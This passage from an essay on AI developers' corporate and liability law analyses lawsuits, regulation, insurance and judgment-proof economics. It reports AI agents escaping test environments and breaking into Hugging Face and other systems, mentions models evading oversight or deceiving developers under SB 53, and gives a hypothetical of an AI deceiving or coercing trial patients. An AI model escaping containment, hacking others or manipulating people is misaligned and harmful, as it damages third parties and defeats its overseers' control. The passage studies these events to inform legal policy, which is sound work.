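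A lawyer who cared only about the directors' legal liability would therefore advise Northgate to write a vaguer plan. California limits this tactic by requiring the framework to cover the listed subjects, so Calder could not leave out testing. But the law sets no minimum length or quality for the tests. Customers, employees and insurers may prefer a company that makes specific promises, and the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk would apply to both companies if they sold their models in the EU. The original New York bill would have dealt with the problem more directly, because whether a risk was unreasonable would not have depended on what either company had promised.

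### The inquiries of 2026

Regulators can sometimes act against AI companies without a new AI statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents from both companies on their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that California has separately sued OpenAI over its safeguards.

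An FTC inquiry doesn't prove a violation, but it gives a board reason to ask questions. If the inquiry ended in a settlement order requiring particular safeguards, the directors would have a clear obligation to make the company follow it. Breaking such an order can be expensive. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order. A deception case would have the same weakness as SB 53, because a company that has promised little is harder to accuse of misleading anyone. The FTC can also act against unfair practices without relying on a promise, but it would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid.

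Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such accidents, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

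They rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption is meant to let developers experiment without first meeting all the requirements for a finished product. Its wording seems to cover an agent that escapes during a test of an unreleased model, even if the agent damages a stranger's computers.

The same article does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test falls into this category once the agent reaches another company's network. That reading is sensible policy, but it fits poorly with the act's definition of real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, because nobody intended these agents to escape. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on the market, since Article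 55 requires developers to keep managing the risks of models they have released. Article 55 also mentions risks that arise from a model's development, which is hard to reconcile with exempting everything before release.

Until the Commission or a court settles the question, directors who rely on careful legal advice that the exemption applies would probably not be breaking the law knowingly. They would still have to consider the laws that the exemption leaves in force, including those on computer crime and compensation for damage.

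California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must address the danger that a model used inside the company will evade oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of that danger. Northgate's escaped internal model was hard to connect to any legal duty in the previous section, but under SB 53 the escape would immediately raise the question of whether the company had followed its own framework. Northgate might not have to report the escape, however, because loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that only damaged other companies' computers would usually have to meet another part of the definition, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

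## Liability large enough to threaten the company

Like safety statutes, ordinary liability can make harm to the public a board's concern, but it does not depend on a legislature passing a law about AI. People whom a company injures can sue it, and if enough of them win, the company may not survive. Its stockholders would then lose their investment, so even directors who care only about stockholders have a reason to prevent the injuries. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, describes how outsiders' claims create risk for a company's directors and officers.

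This argument has five steps. Harm to outsiders must lead to legal claims, the claims must be large enough to endanger the company, and that danger must hurt stockholders. The board must then have a duty to respond, and its response must make the company's products safer. The middle three steps are fairly solid, but the first and last are much weaker.

### How strangers could sue an AI developer

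Ana, the cyclist in the earlier example, sued Northgate for negligence, so she had to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injuries. Negligence law covers careless testing inside a company as well as careless design of what it sells. But carelessness can be hard to prove when no engineer did anything obviously wrong. Petrin argues that rules that depend on a particular person's fault become harder to apply when AI systems are opaque and act autonomously. Rules that require knowledge or intent may not work at all, because nobody at the company may have known what the system would do.

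Product liability avoids some of these problems, since the maker of a defective product can be liable no matter how careful it was. Plaintiffs first have to persuade a court that software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims of this kind proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old. The doctrine covers only what a company supplies to others, so it would be little help to someone harmed by an unreleased model.

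Governments can also sue over a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as clean air or safe roads. Courts disagreed about whether this theory fitted the opioid crisis, but drug companies still paid billions to settle. Consumer protection laws also let states seek penalties for deception without proving that it injured anyone in particular. Lawyers tend to combine these theories. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI alleges negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, and also names Altman, the company's chief executive, as a defendant.

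The developer will often argue that somebody else caused the harm. If criminals use a model to shut down a city's water supply, courts may excuse the developer unless it could have foreseen the crime. That defense is weaker for a company that has published tests of how well its model can hack. In California, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), also bars developers from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame other people.

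Another obstacle to liability matters especially for cyberattacks. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover in negligence for income they lost because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles when the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. If hackers closed a city's shops for a week, most of the shopkeepers' losses would be of this kind.

Contracts can also reduce a developer's exposure. Its terms of use may cap the damages customers can claim or send disputes to arbitration. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), a guest post for companies that buy AI tools, warns that the liability for mishandling these contracts "does not flow to the vendor". Ana never agreed to any terms of use, so those terms could not limit her claim, though a contract might determine whether Northgate or the delivery company ultimately paid her.

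### The suits against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that there were hundreds of agents and that OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

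Bonta's case against OpenAI has only just begun. He claims that the company engaged in unfair competition, partly by misleading people about its safeguards, and that its practices are a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

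*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to return money people lost and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. It might instead count misleading statements, which could make the total far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Even a penalty of that size would be unlikely to endanger OpenAI, and an order restricting how it tests new models might cost it more.

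A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI on September 29 over the break-in, under California's computer crime law (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI told reporters that the suit is "completely without merit". On November 12, four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over a wider set of incidents. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), asks for a court order, not damages. Hugging Face, the company with the most obvious losses, brought neither suit.

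The wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT are more conventional, because they concern identifiable victims and a product on the market. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI for product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and helped him plan it. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. Other families have sued since. In mid-November 2026 Smalley wrote that OpenAI was facing several suits over users' suicides, delusions and violent crimes, and Boone counted at least eight states suing over harm from ChatGPT. One family's verdict would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size, but thousands of similar claims could threaten it, as could states seeking penalties for every user.

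### PG&E and the California wildfires

Claims by outsiders can ruin a large company. In November 2018 a power line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Its equipment had also started many of the fires that swept Northern California in October 2017.

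In January 2019, PG&E told investors in its *Form 8-K* that its liability for the 2017 and 2018 fires could exceed $30 billion, before any fines or punitive damages, and that it expected to file for bankruptcy. It had only about $1.5 billion of liability insurance, according to Greentech Media's *PG&E Officially Files for Bankruptcy Protection*. Bloomberg News' *PG&E files for bankruptcy setting stage for major restructuring* (2019) reported that the company had lost about three-quarters of its market value since the Camp Fire. Stockholders therefore paid heavily for harm to other people. PG&E listed $71.4 billion of assets against $51.7 billion of debts, which suggests that claims can threaten a company's survival well before they exceed what it owns.

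PG&E's victims had a legal advantage that victims of an AI accident would lack. Under the doctrine of inverse condemnation, California courts can make a utility pay for property that its lines burn, without proof of negligence. The courts reason that everyone who benefits from the power lines should share the cost, and they assume that the utility can pass it on to customers.

PG&E settled with the fire victims for $13.5 billion and set up a trust to pay more than 80,000 of them. The settlement also gave the trust PG&E's claims against its former directors and officers. The trust sued them for neglecting safety, and Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the directors and officers had agreed to pay $117 million. The families of the Boeing victims had no such role in the suit against Boeing's directors.

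The directors' insurers paid the $117 million settlement, according to Mealey's *D&O Insurers Agree To Pay $117M To Fund PG&E's Settlement* (2022). The money came from a $200 million policy that PG&E carried for its leaders, NBC Bay Area's *$117 Million Settlement Over PG&E Corporate Mismanagement in 2017, 2018 Wildfires* reported. The bankruptcy plan had limited the Fire Victim Trust's claims to what certain insurance could cover, so the directors' own savings were never at much risk. After lawyers' fees of about $17.5 million and other expenses, the trust received about $99 million, according to *Fire Victim Trust's Supplemental Notice of D&O Settlement* (2023).

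Little of the $117 million settlement reached the people who had lost their homes. A court order required the PG&E Fire Victim Trust to use the money to pay claims by federal agencies that had helped fight the fires and assist victims. The trust's *Fire Victim Trust Reports $117 Million Settlement of PG&E Directors & Officers Lawsuit* explains that paying off the agencies would leave more of any later recoveries for the victims. The settlement was about 0.4% of the $30 billion that PG&E had feared it would owe.

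PG&E is a California corporation, and its directors settled before trial, so the case sets no precedent for Delaware. It is still good evidence that harm to the public can also cause stockholders severe losses, and that the directors may pay almost nothing when it does.

### How large a claim would have to be

The richest AI developers could survive a very large claim. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before it listed its shares. Its $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books, agreed in 2025, was about 1% of that sum. A $30 billion bill like PG&E's would have taken less than a quarter of it.

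California's SB 53 treats an incident that causes more than $1 billion in property damage as potentially catastrophic. Paying for $1 billion of damage would have used less than 1% of Anthropic's cash. A disaster that counts as a catastrophe under the law could therefore be too small to threaten the company, and concern for the company's survival would then give its board no reason to prevent it. Smaller expected losses still matter to stockholders, but the board can weigh them against profit like any other cost.

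Cash is an imperfect measure of how much liability a company can survive. Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a company that has to keep growing to meet its commitments could get into trouble if a lawsuit frightened investors, even if it could afford the judgment. A much smaller liability would endanger a startup with $50 million in the bank.

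### From the company's loss to the directors' duty

Any sensible board would pay attention to a claim that could bankrupt the company, but Delaware law may not require it to. Courts have not settled whether the duty of oversight covers dangers that involve no breach of statute. In Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, lawyers at the firm Akerman noted that no final Delaware decision had applied the duty to a failure of AI governance.

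Petrin agrees that the details of directors' duties over AI are unsettled, but expects the rules on corporate liability to outsiders to help define them. Suppose a court held that a developer was negligent because it tested hacking agents on a network with a route to the internet. Other developers' boards would then know that this practice could lead to liability, and a board that never asked about it would have a harder time excusing its ignorance.

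Outsiders' lawsuits can also serve as warnings to directors. OpenAI's directors can now read Bonta's allegations. If the directors ignored the allegations and agents escaped again in the same way, a stockholder could cite the complaint as a red flag, much as the pension funds in the AmerisourceBergen case cited the opioid suits. Allegations are not proof, but it would be difficult for the directors to claim they had not been warned.

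Stockholders have begun to bring cases that follow this pattern, though not over safety. On November 11, 2026, Phil Rosen, an Alphabet stockholder, filed a derivative suit against the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 12 other directors and officers. Rosen alleges that they let Google train AI on pirated books, copied music and recorded voices, which exposed Alphabet to claims from the people whose work and voices it used (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*). The suit refers to a "tidal wave of litigation" (quoted in Law360, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). Rosen's main theory is that Alphabet's leaders adopted an illegal business plan, so he does not need to show that the company might fail.

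A stockholder has brought a similar copyright case against Apple's leaders, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* reports that investors in Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, have sued over what the company's leaders told them about its AI business. That case does not concern whether the products were safe.

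By early December, no stockholder was publicly known to have sued the directors of an AI developer, or of a major investor in one, over the 2026 break-ins. There are plausible reasons. OpenAI is a private company with relatively few stockholders. Anthropic listed its shares only in November, and Delaware's rule against buying into a lawsuit would generally bar people who bought then from suing over the break-ins. The break-ins also seem to have cost the developers little so far, so a stockholder would have little to recover.

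Petrin thinks that in the long term AI may push the law toward making companies themselves responsible, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal role. Victims might then recover more easily, because they would not have to identify who was careless. But stockholders would find it harder to hold any director responsible for the loss. The threat of liability would influence directors mainly through the share price and their fear of losing their seats.

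### Whether the board would choose safety

Lawsuits sometimes lead to prevention. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after Raine's parents sued. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Bonta was "encouraged" by the company's actions after the suit. This is weak evidence for the argument from survival, though, because one family's claim could not have bankrupted OpenAI, and the company was also under pressure from the press and officials such as Bonta.

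PG&E's history is less encouraging. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. PG&E put the resulting claims from outsiders at about $558 million, and in 2015 its regulator added $1.6 billion in penalties. That bill of more than $2 billion did not make the company safe enough to avoid the wildfires of 2017 and 2018, although managing gas pipelines is a different job from inspecting power lines, and a drying climate had made fires more likely. After the bankruptcy PG&E announced plans to bury power lines, which the trust welcomed as an early sign of change.

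A board that fears a ruinous claim can make the accident less likely or arrange for someone else to bear the cost, which may be cheaper. Suppose Northgate is worth $500 million and faces a 1% chance each year of an accident that would lead to $300 million in claims, an expected cost of $3 million a year. Better testing would cost $1 million a year and halve the risk, saving $1.5 million a year in expected claims, so the board should pay for it.

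Now suppose Northgate's lawyers propose moving the risky product into a subsidiary that has $20 million of assets and would cost $200,000 a year to run. If courts respect the arrangement, Northgate can lose only that $20 million, and its expected loss drops from $3 million to $200,000. Better testing would then save it $100,000 a year, a tenth of what the tests cost. The board would have protected the stockholders without making an accident less likely, and there would be less money to compensate the victims.

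Courts do not always respect such arrangements. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder caused cancer, which it denied, into a new subsidiary that promptly filed for bankruptcy. Judges rejected that attempt and two later ones. A parent company is also liable for its own carelessness, so if Northgate itself trained the model, victims could sue it for training the model badly, whichever subsidiary sold it. Plaintiffs tend to sue every company in a group, and Florida's suit names five OpenAI entities.

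Insurance can encourage safety or weaken the motive for it. An insurer that inspected Northgate's testing and charged a lower premium for careful work would give the board a reason to improve. But if the insurer could not tell careful developers from careless ones, it would charge both the same, and Northgate would gain nothing from extra tests. Some costs cannot be insured. California law forbids insurers to cover penalties or restitution in consumer protection suits by the attorney general, so OpenAI could not pass those costs to an insurer in Bonta's case.

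Northgate could also make business customers sign an indemnity, a promise to repay it for claims arising from their use of the model. This may improve safety when the customer controls the danger, as when a hospital decides whether a doctor must check the model's advice. It does less for safety when the fault is in the model, because the hospital cannot retrain it.

Legislators can give companies the most complete protection from liability. In 2005, after American cities had sued gun makers over shootings, Congress blocked most suits against gun makers for crimes that other people commit with their guns. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower protection for AI developers. It would have shielded them from some claims when professionals such as doctors used their systems, provided the developers disclosed enough about how the systems worked. Requiring disclosure might do some good,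 but a developer with immunity has less reason to fix the dangers it discloses.

Legislators may also limit a company's losses because the public depends on its services. Two months before the Camp Fire, California passed a law to help PG&E with the costs of the 2017 fires. According to PG&E, the law required the state's regulator to cap the company's share of those costs at what it could pay without harming customers or its service. PG&E could borrow to cover the rest, and customers would repay the debt through their bills. California could not easily let its largest utility stop operating, however badly it had maintained its lines. An AI developer whose models run in hospitals, banks and government offices could ask for help on the same grounds.

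## When the harm is larger than the company can pay for

Suppose an accident does $30 billion of damage and wipes out a company worth $30 billion. If the damage had been $300 billion, the stockholders would have lost the same amount, because limited liability limits their losses to the value of their shares. The threat of lawsuits can make harm to strangers matter to a board that serves only stockholders, but once the damage exceeds the company's value, the board has no financial reason to care how much worse the accident gets.

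### Shavell's power company

Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) argues that someone with $30,000 treats an accident carrying $100,000 of liability exactly like one carrying $30,000. His business example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, which could cause billions in losses. The utility may build a plant that is too dangerous to be worth building, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

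An AI developer makes the same two decisions when it chooses whether to release a model and how much to spend on testing it. The release decision needs only four quantities. Let g be the company's gain from the release, p the chance that the release causes a catastrophe, V the value of the company, and H the harm the catastrophe would do to everyone. Stockholders can lose no more than V, so on average they come out ahead if

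g > p × (the smaller of V and H).

Society bears all of the harm, so it comes out ahead only if

g > p × H.

This example uses invented figures: a gain of $20 billion, a company worth $900 billion and a catastrophe that does $5 trillion of harm. The figures are not outlandish. Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading, and *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

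Stockholders break even when p is 20/900, or about 2.2%, and society breaks even when p is 20/5,000, or 0.4%. Between those figures, a board that loyally pursues its stockholders' returns releases the model, and the public loses. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, for example, stockholders gain $20 billion against an expected loss of $9 billion, while the public's expected loss is $50 billion. Directors who had read every safety report could still reach this result.

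Directors with a long-term business reason could also lawfully hold the model back at 1% or 0.1%. The calculation shows only which choice favors stockholders.

The gap between the two break-even points widens as the harm grows relative to the company's value, so on this measure alone, a dangerous model is safer with a more valuable company. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, its board would stop at 1.3% instead of 2.2%. A startup worth $500 million that stood to gain $10 million would stop at 2%, although society's break-even point would be 0.0002%.

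The same gap affects spending on safety. Suppose $8 billion of extra testing would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. That would reduce the public's expected harm by $25 billion but stockholders' expected losses by only $4.5 billion, so a board that considered only stockholders would not pay for the testing.

### What the calculation leaves out

The $20 billion is only the company's gain, and users may benefit too. If the model is worth $30 billion more to its users than they pay for it, the total gain is $50 billion and society's break-even point rises to 1%. The two break-even points are equal when users' benefits reach about $91 billion. Above that, a board that thought only of stockholders would be too cautious. A model that speeds up medical research could plausibly produce benefits that large.

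Competitors complicate the calculation. Suppose two developers have similar models, and releasing one creates a 0.8% chance of catastrophe while releasing both creates a 1% chance. If the first developer has already released its model, the second adds only 0.2 percentage points, or $10 billion of expected harm, and gains $20 billion. Its release looks worthwhile even from the public's point of view. But the two releases together bring in $40 billion and cause $50 billion of expected harm, so the public would have been better off if neither developer had released its model.

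The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $5 trillion as equivalent to losing $50 billion for certain. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, and accounting for that would push society's break-even point below 0.4%.

The most doubtful assumption is that a catastrophe always costs stockholders the company. Victims may be unable to prove carelessness, a court may blame the criminals who used the model, or the government may rescue a developer whose services it needs. Let q be the chance that the company actually has to pay. Stockholders now come out ahead if

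g > p × q × (the smaller of V and H).

The board's break-even point doubles to 4.4% if q is 50%, and rises to 8.9% if q is 25% and to 22% if q is 10%. Society's break-even point stays at 0.4%, because the harm is the same whoever pays for it. The value of q depends on more than the court's decision, because customers and regulators could ruin a company even if it won its case.

A low q also distorts decisions about disasters that the company could afford to pay for. If a catastrophe would do $300 billion of harm and the company were certain to pay, the board and the public would have the same break-even point, 6.7%. If the chance of paying is 25%, the board's break-even point rises to about 27%. When the harm is smaller than the company's value, this gap comes entirely from uncertain liability, not from the limit on what stockholders can lose.

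The victims would also receive less than the stockholders lost. In the example, $900 billion would cover only 18% of the harm, and a bankrupt AI developer would probably sell for much less. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that AI startups consist largely of algorithms, know-how and skilled staff. The staff can leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

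### Why insurance does not fill the gap

Insurance can pay for losses that a company could not cover alone, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

Coverage on the necessary scale may not exist either, as Anthropic warned in the prospectus that Nolan described. The warning alone is weak evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the figures support it. Trout found that the largest liability and property policies cover a few billion dollars and that no company's combined coverage exceeds $20 billion. All US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, less than a quarter of the harm in the example.

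AI developers have far less coverage than that. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper, OpenAI's coverage is reportedly capped at around $300 million. More than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their standard business policies, and specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

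### Extinction as the loss of one company

Human extinction would destroy the company along with everyone else, so it falls partly within the directors' duty. A board that considered only stockholders' returns would have to count it, but only as the loss of V. In the example, that loss is $900 billion, the same as for the $5 trillion disaster, so the board's break-even point is again 2.2%.

Any figure for society's loss is crude. In AXRP's 2024 interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the host noted that US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they write regulations. Eight billion lives at that value come to $80 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. Society would then break even at a risk of one in four million, while the board would accept a risk almost 90,000 times as large.

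Extinction would destroy the company whether or not any court acted, so q, the chance that the company has to pay for the harm, no longer matters. If q is 25%, stockholders' interests favor accepting up to an 8.9% chance of the $5 trillion disaster but only up to a 2.2% chance of extinction, because the company could survive the smaller disaster by avoiding liability.

The prospect of liability would not deter a company from risking human extinction, because no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. Weil, a law professor, told the AXRP podcast that the same is true of any disaster severe enough to stop the legal system from working.

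Stockholders would also die, but the single-firm model does not count their deaths as a loss on their investment. Weil similarly argued that the people who run AI companies would die too, but that their own deaths would not weigh on them as heavily as the deaths of eight billion people should.

### Would a sane board take the risk?

The calculation is probably wrong about how directors would behave if they all believed that p was 2%. Directors have consciences and reputations, which the formula leaves out, and a dozen of them would be unlikely to vote for a 2% chance of killing their own families. AI developers have delayed some models and kept others unreleased.

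But directors rarely face the choice in that form. Nobody can measure p for the next release, and experts disagree widely about the danger from AI in general. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth said 25% or more. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a range of 10% to 25%. Those estimates cover all of AI over many years, so a director can believe them and still think the next model adds almost nothing to the danger.

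Even if every board wants to protect the public, disagreement about the risk can lead one of them to go ahead when it shouldn't. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 1%, and five developers estimate it at 0.2%, 0.6%, 1%, 1.4% and 1.8%, so their average is right. Going ahead is worth the risk to society only if the chance is below 0.4%. Four of the developers therefore hold back, but the one that estimated 0.2% goes ahead. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will badly underestimate the risk.

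Competition also raises the apparent gain from a release. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus closely and had the impression that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. If holding a model back would cost a company $200 billion of future business, its break-even point rises from 2.2% to 22%. Society's break-even point hardly changes, because most of that business would go to another developer. Friedman describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company cuts corners although all would prefer to be careful.

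Founders may not be thinking about money at all. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to pay for a major accident. Leaders of AI companies talk about the technology as if whoever wins the race to build it will decide humanity's future. A founder who believes that, and who trusts competitors less than their own company, can see a risky release as the safer course, though the same convictions could lead another founder to stop.

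Trout tested a liability of $20 billion and found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily absorb it but that several startups could not. He concludes that the race for market share, and competitors' ability to copy safety research without paying for it, probably distort developers' decisions at least as much as their inability to pay. That is persuasive for a $20 billion liability, but no developer in the world could pay $5 trillion.

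### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

Weil proposes collecting the money before the catastrophe. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse, a court would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to reflect the disaster that did not happen. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some people into taking part. Patients fall ill and sue. Their case also shows that the system pursues its task by manipulating people, which could have had much worse results elsewhere.

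Weil sets out a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total harm, excluding those disasters, that the company should have expected. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the risk of disaster, and EA is the average of that measure over all the injuries.

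In the example, there is a 1% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, so N is $50 billion. Suppose the company should have expected $500 million of ordinary injuries, and one plaintiff has a $10 million injury that is typical of the rest. That is a fiftieth of the ordinary harm, so the plaintiff would receive a fiftieth of N, or $1 billion. The company should expect to pay $50 billion across all plaintiffs, more than twice what it gains from the release. The board would now hold the model back if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.4%, as the public would want.

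American courts could not award such damages today. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that they require malice or recklessness, and that there is no precedent for basing them on injuries that never occurred. He thinks they are more likely to come through legislation. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that the awards might violate constitutional due process and that juries' estimates would vary wildly. A developer that cannot predict its liability may benefit more from spending on lawyers than on safety research.

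The deeper problem, which Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability*, is that the scheme would not work for a catastrophe that no near misses precede. It could even encourage a company to remove the small failures that lead to lawsuits while leaving the large danger alone. The formula is meant to prevent this by giving little weight to an injury if preventing it would not also have reduced the risk of disaster, but nobody yet knows how to measure that well.

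Near misses do occur. About a week after the break-in at Hugging Face became public, Weil (2026) wrote in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that it was caused by weakened safeguards and breached containment, the same failures that the gravest scenarios would involve. Hugging Face's own losses may have been modest, but under Weil's formula they could still have led to a very large award.

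Weil would also make developers strictly liable, as the law already does for people who blast with dynamite or, in his example from *Your AI Breaks It?*, keep a pet tiger. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness. One reason for hesitation is Shavell's finding that judgment-proof companies take more care under negligence law. In the testing example, a company under negligence law could escape liability entirely by running the $8 billion of tests. This would save it $9 billion, so it would run them. Under strict liability, the tests would save it only $4.5 billion, so it would skip them. But courts applying negligence law do not treat declining to release a model as a precaution that reasonable care requires, so a company that tested carefully would owe nothing even if it then released a model too dangerous to exist.

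### Compulsory insurance

Most states require drivers to carry liability insurance, and a legislature could require the same of AI developers. Weil prefers this to proposals that would have developers choose and pay private auditors, who may go easy on clients to keep their business. An insurer that covers a careless developer, by contrast, would have to pay if an accident followed. Insurers would also charge more when they could not tell how dangerous a system was, so developers would save money by being open with them.

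As with voluntary insurance, much of the effect of compulsory insurance depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell imagined a utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of coverage. If the insurer can't check how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may take less care than it did without insurance, when at least its own $200 million was at stake. Shavell (2005) reached the same conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. CSIS doubts that insurers can currently observe enough, since they often don't know which models their customers use or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. Insurers could inspect a handful of large developers more easily than thousands of businesses that use AI, but those developers are most secretive about their most important work.

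The main objection is that the coverage would be too small. If the $900 billion company had to buy $20 billion of insurance at a fair price, its break-even chance of disaster would fall from 2.22% to 2.17%. The effect on small developers would be much greater. Without insurance, a startup worth $50 million that expected to gain $5 million from a release would accept a 10% chance of disaster. If it had to buy $10 billion of insurance at a premium that reflected the danger, its limit would fall to about 0.05%.

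Weil admits that for larger catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, since the bill would bankrupt it too. He still expects insurers to reduce the danger indirectly, because tighter containment and closer monitoring of AI agents help prevent disasters of every size. Trout wants a single specialist insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, to cover catastrophes and pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea, but he says it will not happen without a mandate.

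### Sending the rest of the bill to stockholders

If limited liability causes the problem, a legislature could remove it. In a 1991 article, *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that stockholders pay whatever a company cannot pay its victims, each in proportion to their shares. Lenders and suppliers, who can protect themselves by contract, would still have no claim on stockholders.

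Suppose the victims of the $5 trillion catastrophe took everything the $900 billion company owned. Stockholders would owe the remaining $4.1 trillion, so someone with $1,000 of stock would lose the $1,000 and owe about $4,600 more. If all stockholders could pay, they would bear the whole harm, and a board that served only them would stop at 0.4%. This remedy fits the problem best, and it would not require directors to have a duty to the public. The share price would fall whenever investors thought the company was becoming more dangerous, which would get managers' attention long before an accident.

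Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, replied the following year that investors would find ways around the rule. Those with money to lose would sell to people and companies from which courts could not collect, such as foreign funds or shells with no other assets, and the victims would be little better off. An AI developer might also stay private, move abroad or struggle to raise money. Even stockholders willing to pay could not raise $4.1 trillion without selling other investments in a market that the catastrophe had already wrecked.

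Shavell noted that extending a company's liability to others reduces risk only if they have assets and can control the company. This is true of a founder with a controlling stake but not of someone with $1,000 in a pension fund. Delaware already allows a company to give up limited liability in its charter, but no large AI developer is known to have done so. Jeffrey Gordon and John Armour, and separately Steven Schwarcz, would leave stockholders' liability unchanged and change directors' duties instead.

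### The nuclear industry's common fund

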